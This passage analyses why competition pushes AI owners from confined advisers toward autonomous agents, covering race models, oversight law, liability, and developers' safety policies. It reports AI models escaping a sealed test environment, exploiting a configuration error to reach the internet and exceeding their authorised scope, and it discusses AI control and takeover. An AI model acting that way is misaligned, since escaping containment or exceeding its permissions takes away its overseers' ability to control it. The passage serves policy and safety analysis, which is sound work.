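Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They were interested in the temptation to skimp on safety in general, and did not model confinement. Their model has these variables:

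- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 for indifference to 1 for thinking it as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, where c is its capability and s is its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. Capabilities range from 0 to μ. When μ is small, a team can often overtake a more capable rival by dropping its precautions, but when μ is large, the gap in capability is usually too big for that.

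Suppose that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than another team winning, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or total safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is more than 1.

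Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give the following chances of a disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
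| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. However, more rivals can make one less likely when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

More surprisingly, information also does harm, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all teams have full information, the leading team sets its level of precaution at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It therefore drops nearly all its precautions when it is barely ahead, but can keep them if its lead is large.

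In all three situations, the teams accept a higher risk of disaster but finish in the same order as if they had all chosen total safety, with the most capable team first. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams might share technology, merge or agree on common aims.

The model doesn't match confinement exactly. In the model, precautions delay a team while it is building an AI, whereas the first haulage firm's manager slows the firm down and costs it money once the AI is already at work. The first team to finish in the model also wins everything, while haulage firms can share a market. The model may be too optimistic in assuming that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. A team would take more risks if most of the damage would fall on strangers.

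### How long a lead would have to last

A large lead is good for safety in this model. Karnofsky's first-owner reply to Tallinn also relied on a lead, and it works only if the lead is longer than the delay that human approval causes. Suppose an agent acting without approval would take D days to stop all rivals, and human approval makes the job k times as long. An owner who requires approval finishes after kD days. A rival who starts L days later with an equally capable agent, but without requiring approval, finishes after L + D days. The careful owner wins only if L is greater than (k − 1)D. If approval makes the job five times as long, the lead must be more than four times as long as the agent would need without approval.

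Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led it between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. If a careful owner had a seven-week lead and requiring approval made the job five times as long, that owner would win only if an agent working without approval could stop all rivals within about 12 days.

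These figures understate how long a company can stay ahead. Epoch AI counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one small enough to be due to chance. It also ranked models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then its o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI was in first place for more than six months. A company may also have an unreleased model that is well ahead of anything on the index.

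First place on the index gives an AI's owner no power over anybody. GPT-4 led for almost a year, and OpenAI's rivals kept working until one of them overtook it. A short lead would matter more if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few weeks made an enormous difference. Past leads cannot show whether that will happen.

The owner would also have to stop people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI compared the best of these with the best closed models from January to late May 2026 and found that the open models were four months behind on average, or six months by a stricter definition of catching up. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

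With a four-month lead, the careful owner could spend five times as long on a job that takes an agent 30 days. But nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. The owner would have to find everyone who was using a downloaded model dangerously, or make their agents harmless in some other way, and repeat this as newer models appeared.

### The case for stopping at oracles

Owners without a decisive lead need an agreement or a law to keep AI confined. Steve, a LessWrong contributor, replied to Gwern with a defence of oracle research, though he accepted that developers had an economic incentive to build agents. He assumed that researchers could build a safe and honest oracle, and asked whether competition would make it pointless. He later added a note saying that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

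Steve argued that people will always be able to build something more powerful and less safe than whatever safe AI they have. For example, an agent with no limit on its side effects will pursue a goal more effectively than one with a limit. So at some point everyone has to agree not to go further, and they might as well do so once they have oracles, which could already help them develop technology and think more clearly. If they later wanted a safe agent, they could ask the oracle how to build one.

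This is a good reply to anyone who rejects oracles because of competition but expects careful agents to survive it. A reader had made a similar point to Tyler, but Steve also argued that an agreement would be easier to reach over oracles than over agents. He proposed a rule that AGIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". An outside inspector has at least a chance of checking this, whereas nobody can say exactly how small an agent's side effects must be. He also thought a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestricted agent than to remove an existing agent's restraints.

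The second of these advantages has shrunk. Steve admitted that the barrier was probably not very high, and it now seems very low, since 100 lines of code can turn a current language model into an agent. It might be higher for a system that had never learned to use tools.

The rule about pixels is still clear, but it restricts only the machine, not the people who read the screen. The first haulage firm would comply even if its manager copied every booking from the screen without thinking. One commenter on Steve's post quoted Sotala's fear of a "race to the bottom of human control", in which companies or governments give their AIs more autonomy to gain an advantage over competitors, as governments sometimes cut taxes to attract businesses. Companies could compete this way without breaking Steve's rule, by giving the people at the screens less and less time.

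Deciding which systems the rule covers would also be hard. Steve wanted to ban only AGI agents and leave ordinary automation alone, but he wasn't sure where to draw the line. The same commenter quoted Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who argued in 2012 that nobody could draw it rigorously. They asked who would stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing a simple approved formula with a better machine-learning program. The commenter expected a powerful company to insist that its latest upgrade was still narrow AI, especially if a competitor would benefit from a ban.

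### Liability and limits on computing

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed that governments prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and encourage what he calls tool AI. He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky did, because a system with one or two of these properties can still count as a tool. An AI that only booked lorries might qualify even if nobody approved its bookings.

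One of his proposals resembles the liability cost in the two-firm game. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. Owners would then bear costs that might otherwise fall on strangers, and competitors would not need to trust each other.

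Liability works less well against rare disasters, because a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose letting an AI act brings a 0.2 per cent chance each month of causing damage worth 1,000 in the units of the two-firm game. The expected damage is 2 a month, which should be enough to make the firm keep its AI as an adviser. But a firm worth 50 can lose only 50, so its expected cost is 0.1 a month and acting is profitable again. A government could require the firm to insure itself against the full amount, if an insurer were willing to sell such a policy.

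Aguirre also proposed legal caps on how much computing anyone may use to train or run an AI, partly to stop systems from operating too quickly. Such a cap would reduce the advantage an agent gets from speed. He thinks governments could enforce it because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and those companies could build security features into them. This looks easier than inspecting every haulier's booking system. However, developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing, so a government would have to keep lowering the cap.

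Aguirre argues that the companies and countries racing to build AGI are mistaken about what they would gain, because an AGI would take power instead of giving it to its owner. If they all believed this, they would have much less reason to race. Until they do, a country that imposes liability or caps alone is in the same position as a firm that is liable when its competitor isn't. Aguirre accepts that his plan needs international cooperation.

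### Oversight rules in Europe and the American military

Governments have already written some rules on human oversight. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that a person can understand and override their output, and can stop the systems themselves. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Booking lorries would probably not count, but assigning jobs to drivers based on their past behaviour might.

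Most of the Act's oversight rules require that a person can monitor a system and intervene, but not that they approve each action beforehand. The rule that comes closest to requiring approval covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. An owner can therefore comply fully with the Act and still let most high-risk systems act without prior approval.

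Competition can weaken a rule before any firm has to obey it. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026, because an amendment that took effect in July had postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because technical standards weren't ready, and as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive.

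The American directive on autonomous weapons also allows machines that act, since the human judgement it calls for doesn't always mean a person must approve each shot. The 2023 version lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which is also when the pressure to remove the human is likely to be greatest.

Armed forces have some reasons to remove human control that don't apply to hauliers. In a 2016 argument that also appears in the comments on Steve's post, the philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out that a remotely piloted drone needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. A submarine that must stay silent before a battle can't use one. Human pilots may also be too slow for air combat, and operating drones for hours is expensive and so boring that it causes accidents. Some of these reasons concern cost, but a drone that must wait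 for approval is useless when its link fails, however many operators its owner employs.

### Promises and pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have had to decide whether to keep safety limits that their rivals might not share. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

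Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic gave, so the change may be weaker evidence for premise 3 than it looks. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider it had made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) did not blame competitors directly. It wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

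Some of these reasons would apply to a company without rivals. But Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the leading model typically stays ahead for only seven weeks, Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

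The policy's earlier history suggests that competitors can also copy one another's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication. California, New York and the EU have since started to require developers to publish such plans. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost. Competition seems to have put the most pressure on the promise to stop, without affecting the precautions that cost little.

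OpenAI has paused training more than once after safety incidents. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a sealed test environment. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

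OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI had in effect tightened the limits on its most advanced research systems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always removes such limits.

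But OpenAI acted only after its models had got out, and the 11-day delay was less than a quarter of the typical lead. The episode shows that a leading developer can withstand a short delay after an alarming incident. An owner who confined its AI permanently would have to withstand much more than that. The box was also for research, and did not commit OpenAI to selling only systems that advise.

### Companies that ask for limits

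Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026, shortly before that pause. OpenAI also disclosed that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). In the race model, such cooperation could lower the risk by reducing enmity.

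Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that any of these companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. They named domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down together. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had postponed its sale until after 2026 while it worked on safety.

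At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for binding rules. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports his requests for independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. A typical leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, which is less than even a 60-day pause. A company that paused alone could expect to lose its lead, which would explain why Amodei wants the law to impose the pause on everyone.

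His request is what the two-firm game predicts from an owner who prefers 3 each to 2 each but can't trust its rival. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, instead called the plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed cost of such rules and small ones can't. A company might ask for the same law whether it wanted safety or fewer competitors.

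A disadvantage that a company accepts voluntarily is better evidence of its motives than one the law imposes. Anthropic had recently postponed some releases and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, almost as long as the typical lead over competitors. This suggests that fear of falling behind does not always determine what a company does, although the delay was temporary and Anthropic chose its length.

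Eleven weeks after the September statements, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls include monitoring whether models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways.

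Neither the accord nor Amodei's list would require AI to stay an adviser. The companies were discussing how quickly to build agents and how closely to watch them. Premise 4 was therefore largely true in late 2026 for owners who wanted to switch from advisers to agents, although a law could still change that.

### Adoption without higher profits

Premise 3 also implies that, if acting brings a large extra return, ordinary firms that let their AIs act should be taking business from those that don't. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were deploying agents widely, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent.

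One explanation is that agents aren't yet worth much. Many may still wait for a person to approve what they do, and others may speed up work that wasn't holding the business back, as happened when software developers produced extra code. In that case, a firm loses little by keeping its AI as an adviser.

The two-firm game offers another explanation. When both hauliers let their AIs act, each firm's profit falls from 3 to 2, because customers receive the savings. So agents could spread through a whole industry without raising any firm's profits, and still ruin a firm that refused to use them. McKinsey's figures can't show which explanation is right, because they don't compare customer losses at firms that use agents with those at competitors that use equally capable AI only for advice.

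Firms may also adopt agents before they lose any business. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It attributes developers' interest in agents to user demand and investor excitement. A haulage manager who reads that 40 per cent of large companies are deploying agents may give his AI the password to the booking system even if he has never lost a contract to a firm that uses agents.
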